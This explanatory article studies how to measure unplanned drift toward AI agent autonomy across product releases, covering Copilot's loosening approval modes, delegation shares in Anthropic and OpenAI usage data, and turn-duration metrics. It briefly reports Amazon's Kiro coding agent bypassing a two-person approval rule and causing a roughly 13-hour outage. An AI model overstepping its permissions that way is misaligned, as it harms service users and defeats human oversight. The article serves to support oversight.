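# Indicators for detecting unplanned drift toward autonomy across AI product releases

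## What drift toward autonomy is and why it can go unnoticed

Drift toward autonomy is a sustained rise, across successive releases of an AI product, in how much the product does without human direction or oversight. The term applies chiefly to agents, which are AI systems with tools for taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Companies often plan and advertise such a rise, but it can also build up from small changes to the model, the settings and people's habits, without anyone having decided on the total increase. Detecting this requires measuring autonomy the same way in each release, using indicators, which are observable quantities that serve as evidence of it.

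### GitHub Copilot, 2021 to 2026

GitHub introduced its coding assistant Copilot in 2021. The early product mainly completed code, proposing the next lines for the programmer to accept or ignore. In October 2024 GitHub announced Copilot Edits, which rewrites several files at once. The programmer picks the files, reviews the changes and accepts or undoes them. Agent mode followed in preview early in 2025. Copilot now kept working until it had finished every subtask, including ones the user had not specified, and it suggested terminal commands and asked the user to run them (GitHub, 2025). By 24 February, Copilot ran the commands itself after the user approved each one (Nikolic, 2025).

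The approval requirement then loosened in stages. In April 2025, Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor in which many people use Copilot, gained an option to remember an approval for a session, a workspace or the whole application, along with an experimental setting that let every tool run without confirmation (Visual Studio Magazine, 2025). The June 2025 release added automatic approval of selected terminal commands, which Nikolic had listed as planned work in February. With the February 2026 release, users could turn on automatic approval of everything by typing a short command into the chat box (GitHub, 2026). The next version, released on 9 March 2026, added a menu with three levels, called Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). Default Approvals shows confirmation dialogs according to the user's settings. In Autopilot, agents approve their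 own actions, retry after errors and work until the task is complete (GitHub, 2026).

Each step included something that could reassure a reviewer. Copilot Edits had an undo button, and agent mode asked for approval before every command. The approve-everything setting was released as an experiment and Autopilot as a preview. A reviewer comparing two consecutive releases would have seen only one more menu option. The change from a tool that completes lines of code to one that runs commands and approves them itself is visible only when comparing the first release with the latest.

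Some changes also reduced autonomy. In September 2025, agent mode began to require explicit confirmation before changing sensitive files, heise online reported in *Visual Studio Code 1.104*. According to GitHub (2025), the same release improved the controls for approving terminal commands automatically. Counting features therefore won't show which way the product moved overall, because that also depends on how people used it.

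### Model, product and user

People often confuse three things when they call a product autonomous: what its model can do, what the product permits, and what users let it do. Of these, developers test the model's abilities most heavily before release. What the product permits depends on its tools and its permission modes, the settings that determine which actions an agent may take without asking a person first. Copilot's three levels are permission modes. Customers also influence what the product permits, since administrators at a company that buys Copilot can prevent users from skipping permission prompts, a control introduced in GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

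A default is the setting a user gets without choosing one, but companies use the word loosely, so their announcements need careful reading. GitHub's *Agent mode is now generally available with MCP tools support* (2025) described agent mode as "on by default" in Visual Studio, a Microsoft development program separate from Visual Studio Code, then explained how to switch from Ask to Agent. "Default" there meant that the option was available. In June 2026, the release notes for Visual Studio Code (2026) described Autopilot as "enabled by default", but they give no initial value for the separate setting that controls the level at which a new chat starts. A default that makes an agent act unprompted for everyone who never opens the menu is a much larger change than making the option available.

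The remaining part is what users let an agent do, which determines autonomy in practice. Two programmers can have the same editor and the same model. One makes advisory use of Copilot, in which the system informs or drafts and the person acts. The other prefers delegated use, in which the system carries out a task, and relies on auto-approval, which lets actions run without a person approving each one (through a user setting, a rule or an automated check). Autonomy, the degree to which a deployed system works without human direction or oversight, differs between them even though their software is the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls autonomy "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

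Tests before release cannot reveal this drift because they have to hold the user's part fixed, usually by leaving the user out or by scripting one. Benchmarks of agent safety fix the user's role this way, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, so they never vary the moment at which a person could have stopped the agent. But the user's part changes after release, partly because of the release itself. Remembered approvals accumulate. People have less reason to check a model that makes fewer mistakes, and they may start approving actions in bulk even if no menu changes. The user base also changes, which can produce a composition effect. An average then moves because different people now use the product, or use it for different work, even though nobody's habits have changed.

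### Levels of autonomy and action space

Judging whether autonomy has risen requires a way to compare levels of it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contains a scale based on the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | Everything |
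| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and executes, and asks for advice and preferences | Give feedback, pause, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker, lacks a credential or reaches an action that needs sign-off | Approve or reject, supply what is missing |
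| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all decisions | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch |

Code completion is level 1. Autopilot comes closest to level 5, though a Copilot user can change the permission level at any time, which a true level 5 would not allow. One release of one product can therefore cover most of the scale, and a single programmer may move up and down it in an afternoon. A single level describes such a release poorly, so it is better to track the share of use at each level.

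This scale is hard to apply to drift, though. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, and their main claim is that developers can choose the level deliberately, whatever the agent's capability. Under that definition, a change in users' habits isn't a change in autonomy. Their proposed safeguard also misses such changes. A third party would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and the developer would renew the certificate when the agent's technical specifications or environment changed, but not when users stopped reading approval prompts. To detect drift, the scale has to describe how people actually use the agent, which depends only partly on its design.

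*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls levels of autonomy a fallacy, arguing that the move to agents is a break in architecture and has no degrees. It recommends auditing the developer's explicit decisions about which functions a model may call, which outside services it can reach, and how tightly a sandbox confines it. Those decisions are easier to verify than any level of autonomy, and an auditor should check them. But they cover only what the product permits, so the audit would give the same result for both of the programmers described above.

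The objection does point to something the levels leave out, the agent's action space. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Action space and autonomy vary separately. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but a much smaller action space. Adding an action tool, which lets an agent change something outside itself rather than only read or analyse, widens its action space but may not change its autonomy.

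The harm an agent can cause depends on both its independence and its action space. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was assigned to fix a bug. Running with an engineer's extra permissions, it bypassed a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems and caused an outage of about 13 hours in a cloud service in mainland China. The agent's independence mattered, and so did the action space it got from the engineer's account.

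Drift toward autonomy across releases differs from two related ideas. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose the means. It also uses the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes in an agent's behaviour through accumulated interaction, which can happen within a single version over days. Drift toward autonomy is a trend from version to version, and it can occur even if every individual agent behaves the same from its first task to its last.

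### When a rise counts as unplanned

A rise in autonomy is unplanned if no one recorded a decision to bring it about, even if the product team intended it. The definition relies on records because nobody can reliably check a year later what a team had in mind, but they can check whether a dated document exists.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes an adequate record for one software team. The team's workflow definitions let agents make routine updates to outside code without human involvement. Agents also build ordinary features on their own, but they must ask a person about ambiguities, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. Any change to the login module needs a human-approved plan before work starts. Months later, the team reviews what happened and revises these levels of autonomy, again in writing. If an agent began changing the login module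 without a plan, anyone could see from the record that the team had never agreed to it.

Under the same test, the release of Copilot's Autopilot option can count as planned while growth in its use does not. GitHub clearly decided to add the option, which its announcement presented as a way to run "fully autonomous agent sessions". Whether anyone decided how much of Copilot's use should take place in Autopilot is a separate question. Suppose the share of sessions run in Autopilot rose from 5% to 50% within a year, and no document named that shift as a goal. The rise would be unplanned, even though someone had built every option on purpose. A decision with another aim, such as a faster model or fewer annoying dialogs, would make the rise planned only if the record also named less human involvement as an intended result. An unplanned rise may still suit the company very well, since "unplanned"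 describes how the change came about, not whether it is good.

### What a usable indicator needs

*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists about eleven metrics practitioners can track, including the mean time between interventions, the number of agent actions per human instruction and the "percentage of actions auto-approved vs rejected". The last one shows that a plausible metric can leave out a lot, since it doesn't cover actions that a person reviewed and approved.

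An indicator needs a fixed definition. To measure the share of actions that run without a person's approval, for example, someone must decide whether to count an action when the user approved its type last week and the editor saved that approval. The word "agent" also needs defining. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard meaning and quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". If independence is part of the definition, a product counts as an agent only once it has become autonomous, so the average autonomy of agents can hardly fall. Defining agents by their tools avoids this problem.

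It also needs a stated unit. Approval rates can be measured per action, session, user or turn, where a turn is one stretch of work by an agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The choice of unit affects the result, because a few people running Autopilot all night can multiply the number of unapproved actions while the share of users who rely on auto-approval stays flat.

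The measurement must also be repeatable across versions, which is hard because products change. Autopilot sessions can't be counted for dates before March 2026, because the mode didn't exist. A count of people who had turned on the experimental setting of April 2025 could miss those who later got the same effect from the new menu. The workable approach is to define the indicator by what happens (an action ran and no person approved it) and to map each version's settings onto that definition.

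Finally, readers should know in which direction a measurement tends to err. When Anthropic had its model Claude judge whether a person was involved in individual agent actions, manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody, but sometimes found a person who wasn't there. The resulting figure is therefore an upper bound on human involvement. To show a trend, the error must also stay about the same size. If the company switches to a more accurate classifier between two releases, measured involvement will drop even if users have changed nothing.

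An indicator that meets these conditions still needs a baseline and a trigger. The baseline is the reference period or value against which later measurements are compared. The trigger is a level or rate of change, fixed in advance, at which a review must take place.

### Whether rising autonomy is bad in itself

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users cede more control. Errors in the underlying model cascade through multi-step work, an attacker who hijacks an agent can use it to extract confidential information, and misplaced trust lets one harm lead to another. They oppose developing systems that write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. They base their argument on a systematic reading of research, product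 marketing, industry surveys and news, sorted by the values at stake. This evidence shows that the mechanisms are plausible but doesn't measure how fast harm grows with autonomy. For some values, such as an agent's usefulness as an assistant, both benefits and risks increase with autonomy.

Their own scale would not capture much of what happened to Copilot. It ranks systems by how far the model controls the program, from processing text to creating and running new code, and none of its code patterns includes a step for human approval. Switching on auto-approval would move a product up the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang but not up this one.

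On the other view, more autonomy may simply reflect trust that an agent has earned. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) compares agents with self-driving cars and proposes reducing human intervention gradually as agents show consistent, predictable behaviour. Osmani ties the right level of autonomy to how easily people can verify and undo the work. He would give an agent more freedom on a payment system with strong tests and clean rollback than on a documentation task where nobody can say what the correct text is. He also has a low opinion of approval prompts, because people tire of them and then grant far broader access than the work needs.

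Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve types of failure and found all twelve at both low and high autonomy, so keeping a person involved at every step doesn't guarantee that failures will be prevented. At high autonomy, however, they found harm to people who had never used the agent, actions that no one could undo, and supervision that lapsed while the system still seemed to work. Publicly reported cases can't show how often any of this happens per task.

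The disagreement matters less for unplanned drift, because the earned-trust argument applies only if someone has reviewed the agent's record and loosened control under a defined policy. If no one made that decision, the agent may still deserve the trust, but no one has verified that it does.

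## Measuring how much use is delegated rather than advisory

The share of use that people delegate is a natural first indicator of drift toward autonomy, because a company can calculate it for both a chat window and an agent that works unattended. The company samples conversations, classifies each by how the person and the system divided the work, and calculates the fraction that were delegated. Every step involves a choice. In Anthropic's public series, switching the classifier changed the share more than thirteen months of use did.

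### The Anthropic Economic Index

That series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and a million from its API, the interface through which developers' own software sends requests to the model. Claude then answers set questions about each anonymised transcript, and one of the answers assigns it to a pattern of interaction. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define five patterns:

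- Directive: the user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude work through a task together.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

Directive conversations and feedback loops count as automation, and the rest as augmentation.

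Automation in this sense is broader than delegated use. Anthropic's examples include "translate this document" (directive) and a request to edit an email and then make it more casual (feedback loop). In a chat window, the person still decides whether to send the email, so this use is advisory and the automation share on Claude.ai probably overstates delegation. The label can also hide change over time. Once Claude has a tool that sends email, the same request can end with a sent message, and the classifier may still label it the same way.

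| Claude.ai sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

The values up to November 2025 come from the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). Those for February come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an unofficial summary of the March edition. Anthropic itself describes the rise in augmentation only as slight.

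The change in usage up to August 2025 looked like drift. The directive share rose from 27% to 39% in eight months, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Appel and colleagues offered two explanations: better models needed fewer corrections, or users had become more confident delegating whole tasks. Because a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, had classified the August sample, they also ran the same conversations through the older Sonnet 3.7. Directive use still rose significantly, but automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. At 45%, augmentation would still have been ahead unless more than 10% of conversations fell into neither group, and only about 4% did in the published August figures. Whether automation had overtaken augmentation therefore depended on which model classified the conversations.

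By November the directive share had dropped back to 32%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. It still concluded that the underlying trend was toward automation, since the share remained above its level of a year earlier. The evidence for that trend is thin, because automation rose by three points between January 2025 and February 2026, less than the four-point difference between the two classifiers.

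The mix of users also affects the directive share. According to Business Data Solutions, the share in February was 29.4% among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 38.1% among everyone else. If newcomers went from half of all conversations to 70%, the directive share would rise by 1.7 points without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic notes that its Super Bowl adverts brought in many first-time users during the sampling period, so this effect is a real possibility. Appel and colleagues had checked that a change in the mix of tasks did not cause the 2025 rise, which appeared across a wide range of occupations, but they acknowledged that the user base might have changed.

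Established users iterated more and delegated less than newcomers, which also went against Anthropic's earlier hypothesis that experienced people would automate more. But the sample contains only people who kept using Claude, so it can't show how any individual's habits developed.

### The fall in API automation

The automated share of traffic changed much more on the API than on Claude.ai. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of API traffic followed automation patterns, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Appel and colleagues attributed this to the programmatic nature of API use. Automated use still dominated the API in November, but in the February 2026 data, Anthropic found that API automation had "decreased sharply". The main text of the March edition gives neither the new share nor a cause. PPC Land, a trade outlet, attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, but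 that is its own interpretation.

Other findings in the March edition suggest that the automation share of API traffic fell because the mix of traffic changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to supply a large share of the sampled API traffic as programmers moved work there from Claude.ai. Programmers often stay in a Claude Code session and reply to it, so its records may look more collaborative than those of, say, automated billing support. Claude Code also splits one piece of work into many small API calls, which the index labels as distinct tasks. Anthropic describes the coding work as moving to "more automated workflows", so the spread of delegation may itself have lowered the automation share by adding many of these records.

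Even two indicators taken from the same chat conversations can move in opposite directions. Anthropic also has Claude rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much autonomy the user gave it. Business Data Solutions lists an average of 3.38 on Claude.ai in November and 3.41 in February, while the automation share fell by a percentage point. Both changes are tiny. With a million conversations, almost any difference is statistically significant, so significance alone shouldn't count as evidence of drift.

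In June 2026 Anthropic changed the method, saying that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. It replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produced, such as an explanation, a report or an app. It also pooled chat with Cowork, a product in which Claude can work on its own for hours. Continuous sampling fixes a weakness of the old method, because use varies over time. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and the February sample fell in a student holiday in some countries, which helped to reduce coursework from 19% to 12% of conversations. But pooling makes the old series harder to continue, because a share for chat and Cowork together can't be compared directly with one for chat alone. The main text of the June edition does not update the overall split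 between augmentation and automation.

### Codex's share of users and of tokens

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) treats Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, as the agentic product and ChatGPT as the conversational one. It then calculates how much of people's combined use of the two goes through Codex. The study covers individuals on personal plans, users on Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers extract the patterns, so the researchers do not read the messages. Every author worked for OpenAI as an employee or paid contractor, so the company is reporting on its own product.

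The table covers the 28 days to 11 June 2026. Its last column counts output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates.

| Population | Active users who used Codex at least once | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Agentic use among individuals is rare when measured by users but makes up a sixth of tokens, because the few people who use Codex use it heavily. Based on these figures, the average individual Codex user generated roughly twenty or more times as many tokens there as the average individual generated in ChatGPT.

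User share is a poor measure of how deeply people use a tool, since a single use in 28 days is enough to count. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, makes the same criticism of Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which counts anyone with one intentional action in 28 days as an active user. Occasional users are counted the same as people whose jobs the tool has reshaped.

A product's share of tokens can be calculated in two ways. Among engineers in organisations, Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers generated. The first figure is an average of each engineer's share, so anyone who never used Codex counts as zero. The second adds up everyone's tokens before calculating the share, so the heaviest users dominate it. The phrase "Codex's share of tokens among engineers" could describe either figure. For legal staff, the two figures were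 1.9% and 17.6%.

Not all Codex use is delegated. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns called at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, the supposedly conversational product. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy for delegation, partly because some tool calls occur in simple conversations. Counting only calls to action tools would measure delegation more closely.

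In 2025, Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT prompts into "asking" and "doing". Asking made up nearly half of all prompts and was more common than doing. This split resembles the one between advisory and delegated use, but a request to write an email could plausibly count as doing even though the person still reviews and sends it. The split also describes how people used ChatGPT in 2025, so it is a poor baseline for a product in which a fifth of turns now call tools.

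### How the unit changes the result

The measured share of delegated work can change greatly depending on whether sessions or turns are counted. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If people wrote half their posts in Claude Code and half in chat or Cowork, and only the Claude Code posts counted as delegated, delegation would be 50% by session but about 7% by turn. Counting turns understates delegation because people take fewer turns when they hand over more of a task.

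Counting tokens errs in the opposite direction, overstating delegation. In the same data, conversations that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Someone who asks for fifteen explanations and delegates building one app has delegated one conversation in sixteen, or 6%, but about half of the tokens. Counting tool calls would overstate delegation further, because an explanation may need none.

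The choice of unit can also reverse a trend. For example, a company might have 100 users, 20 of whom use its agent and each generate ten times as many tokens as each of the others. A year later it has 400 users, and the 40 who use the agent each generate thirty times as many tokens as each of the others. The number of people delegating has doubled, but their share of users has fallen from 20% to 10%, while the agent's share of tokens has risen from 71% to 77%. Such a reversal is likely whenever a product attracts casual users faster than its early users increase their use.

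### When use moves to another product

A delegated share calculated within one product leaves out the people who move to another. In an invented example, a company has a chat product and an agentic product, and people move 400 of the 1,000 tasks they do across the two from chat to the agent. They delegated 40% of those 400 tasks in chat, and they delegate 60% with the agent.

| | Chat | Agentic product | Both |
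|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks before | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Delegated before | 360 (40%) | 80 (80%) | 440 (44%) |
| Tasks after | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Delegated after | 200 (40%) | 320 (64%) | 520 (52%) |

Delegation as a whole rises by eight points, even though the delegated share stays flat in chat and falls in the agent. Two teams that each tracked only their own product would correctly report no rise. Anthropic's February figures look similar, with automation nearly flat on Claude.ai and down in the API, but it's unclear from the published text whether the total rose.

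The overall share is S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where each w is a product's share of all tasks and each s is the delegated share within that product. A change in S is the sum of a within-product part and a between-product part. The within-product part is each product's average weight times the change in its delegated share, summed over both products. The between-product part is each product's average delegated share times the change in its weight, summed the same way. In the example, the within-product part is −4.8 points and the between-product part is +12.8 points, for a total rise of eight points.

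The negative within-product part is misleading if taken alone. The agent's delegated share fell because the newcomers delegate less than its first users did, even though they delegate more than they used to in chat. Separating these effects requires comparing the same kind of work in both products, as Anthropic's June edition does. On the five-point autonomy scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and higher for 26 of 31 types of output. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Model choice does not fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26 among conversations served by Sonnet models. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. However, people who choose Claude Code may delegate more in any product, and the comparison doesn't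 follow the same person from one product to the other.

Even so, the gap is large enough to make shifts in use between products worth tracking. If a tenth of chat conversations moved to Claude Code and took on its average score, the combined score would rise by about 0.04, more than the score on Claude.ai rose between November and February.

Such a move can also be quick. Codex's share of tokens in OpenAI functions such as legal and recruiting rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, then to roughly 75% within a month. OpenAI was running training sessions to spread Codex at the time, so the rise was at least partly intended. An indicator that covered only ChatGPT would have measured a shrinking share of those tokens, and a quarterly sample could have missed most of the climb.

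### Which share to report

The best headline figure is the delegated share of sessions, pooled across all of a company's products. A session is one chat conversation or one working session with an agent, so a blog post counts once whether it took thirteen exchanges or a single prompt. The company should also publish each product's share and number of sessions, so that readers can tell how much of a change came from people switching products. The counts also matter because a flat share would conceal growth in use, such as the more than fivefold increase in Codex's weekly active users between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

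The definition of "delegated" has to be the same in every product. Where logs exist, the company should check the classifier against them. Anthropic did this in a separate study of Claude Code. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work, and the researchers compared these labels with telemetry, the software's automatic records. Of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% showed code changes. A similar check could test whether a session labelled as delegated had changed a file or sent a message.

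Sessions are an imperfect unit because a long one may contain several tasks, and it may be unclear which API calls from a customer's software belong together. The company should group API calls by workflow where it can, and otherwise report API traffic separately instead of combining single calls and whole conversations in one count.

The average of each user's delegated share and the pooled token share both belong beside the headline figure. The per-user average weights everyone equally and shows whether delegation is spreading. Anthropic's June survey calculated this kind of per-person automation share from up to 20 sessions per respondent, excluding people with fewer than five. The pooled token share indicates how much of the system's output comes from delegated work, and so roughly how much there is for people to check. If the token share rises while the per-user average stays flat, either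 a minority of users is delegating far more or the agent is writing more per task.

When the classifier or a definition changes, the company should run at least one old sample through both versions and publish both results, as Appel and colleagues did.

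## Measuring how long agents run without a person

The delegated share of sessions counts a task an agent finishes in thirty seconds the same as one that takes three hours. Turn duration, the time one turn takes, distinguishes them. A company can usually get it from its product's logs without having a model judge transcripts. But it is only a rough indicator of autonomy, because it also depends on how fast the model works, who uses the product and what time is included in the measurement.

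### When the clock starts and stops

Anthropic times each turn in Claude Code, but other researchers measure time differently. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who publish their coding agents' logs. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* documents a method for timing requests in logs from Claude and Codex. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams.

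| Source | What the clock covers | How it treats waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From Claude starting work to finishing, asking or being interrupted | Main text does not specify |
| Baumann and colleagues | From the user's prompt to the agent's response; a question alone does not end the turn | Leaves out waits for user input |
| University of Washington | From the user's message to the agent's final response | Includes waits for tools, excludes the wait for the next message |
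| Johnston and colleagues | All active time in a person's Codex turns that day | Includes gaps of up to 30 minutes, removes longer ones |
| Jellyfish Research | Whole minutes between one human input and the next | Includes idle gaps |

These rules can greatly change the measured run time. The Codex rule, for example, counts a 25-minute wait for the user as run time but leaves out a single 40-minute test.

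A person may be involved throughout a long turn. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, and Anthropic doesn't stop timing a turn when the user gives an approval, so a 45-minute turn may contain dozens of approvals or none.

Restarting the time count at every message can also understate how long agents work without a person. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment in which five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft, without research advice or permission requests. After the start, they received 19 messages in total, all from a second agent that managed them, mostly to resume work after a usage limit. Counting every message as the start of a turn would split the five runs into 24 turns.

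Comparing turns across products is even harder. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex from scripts, and Codex logged exactly one completed turn per session, however much work it had done. A company should therefore compare a product with its own earlier releases and time the runs the same way in each.

### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic studied Claude Code for depth, because it could follow sessions in its own product from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API for breadth. Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, so Claude judged each call separately, scoring its risk and its autonomy from 1 to 10. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

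For privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the API transcripts, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. They also couldn't tell real deployments from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards. Because they sampled individual calls, agents that make many calls count the most, and software engineering supplied nearly half the sample. If programmers' agents began making twice as many calls per task, the average score would move towards theirs even if no customer changed how it supervised its agents.

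The run-length results do not depend on the classifier because they come from elapsed time in Claude Code. However, they cover only interactive sessions with that one product between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly all of that use is programming.

The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January.

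### Why the tail moved and the median did not

A small group of ambitious users can double the 99.9th percentile of turn duration while ordinary use stays the same. Among 100,000 turns, the 100 longest determine that percentile. If users add 100 turns of an hour each, it rises to an hour. The median barely changes, because it moves up only fifty places among tens of thousands of turns of nearly the same length.

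A stable median can also hide change. Anthropic expects the median to be stable in a fast-growing product, because newcomers have less experience and give Claude less latitude. If established users' turns grew longer while newcomers added short ones, the median could stay the same. Reporting it separately for people who joined before and after a fixed date would show this.

The pattern is similar in the public data from Baumann and colleagues. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Between January and September 2026 the median barely changed, while the tail fluctuated. Some of that fluctuation is probably noise. The dataset contains about 229,000 prompts from roughly eight months, so on average fewer than seven turns a week lie beyond the 99.9th percentile. The 99th percentile, or the share of turns longer than a fixed limit such as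 ten minutes, would be a better indicator for a product with this much traffic.

Over the same months, the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Part of that rise may reflect a change in which repositories were included, since the number contributing more than tripled between April and September. Even so, someone tracking only the median turn would have missed a large change in who writes the code.

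### Smooth growth and the deployment overhang

Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended only on a model's abilities, turn length would jump at each launch. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved. Anthropic's staff also intervened less per session while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company infers a "deployment overhang" from these two findings, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

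The overhang is plausible, but the smoothness of Anthropic's chart is weak evidence for it. The chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which spreads an overnight jump over a week. Users may also need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would make the rise after a release gradual. According to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, the tail rebounded from its early-2026 dip when Claude Opus 4.6 was released. If that is right, at least one movement coincided with a new model.

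Whatever its cause, a smooth rise is hard to notice from one version to the next. An increase of twenty minutes over about three months is roughly a minute and a half a week, which few people would question. If the overhang is real, keeping the same model would not stop the drift, because users could continue to give it longer tasks.

### Why METR's time horizon is different

Anthropic contrasts its findings with the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

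That gap does not mean that users withheld four hours of autonomy, because an agent may finish in half an hour what takes a person five hours. METR's test, like others that leave out the user, would also give the same result if every Claude Code customer switched on auto-approval tomorrow. Jellyfish Research confuses the time a task takes a person with the time an agent runs when it extends METR's trend to predict agents that can "run for as long as 4 hours" by the end of 2026. The time horizon can help show whether a longer tail is within a model's abilities, but not whether people are supervising the model less.

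### Codex run time, parallel agents and task length

Johnston and colleagues measured how long Codex worked for each person per day, adding together turns that overlapped. On 11 June 2026 the total for the median OpenAI employee was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since 7 April. OpenAI's summary of the research, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), gives "more than 60 hours", so the exact level is uncertain. Outside OpenAI the totals were much lower, though the 99th percentile grew by about 25% among users in organisations and 50% among individuals.

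Seventy-one hours of run time in a day is about what three agents would total working around the clock. It could be three unbroken runs or 284 turns of 15 minutes each, so daily run time can't replace turn duration. It does capture parallel work, which turn duration leaves out. In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of users in organisations and 63.9% of individual users never had turns in different threads overlap for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users had no such overlap, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at some point.

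The Codex researchers also had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task requested by a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests worth eight hours, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI calls the estimates directional rather than exact. Like METR's, they use human time, but they describe what people asked for, whether or not Codex succeeded.

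The phrase "at least one" makes these increases hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of all requests are eight-hour tasks. A person who sends ten requests a month has an 18% chance of making at least one, and a person who sends forty has a 55% chance. The share of users could therefore triple because people use Codex more often, with no change in the kind of task they give it. Reporting the share of requests above each threshold would remove this effect. That share would still depend on thread length, because the first turn in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be worth over an hour.

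### Long runs among Jellyfish's customers

Jellyfish Research found that the 99th percentile turn in its customers' Claude Code records lasted 27 minutes and the 99.9th lasted 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. The difference may come from the customers, from newer models or from the timing, which includes periods when the software is idle. Jellyfish's median of one minute is the smallest value its formula can produce, so it cannot show whether the typical turn changed by a few seconds.

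Some of the longest runs involved little work. In a small sample, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish records both active and total minutes, and the ratio between them would identify such cases.

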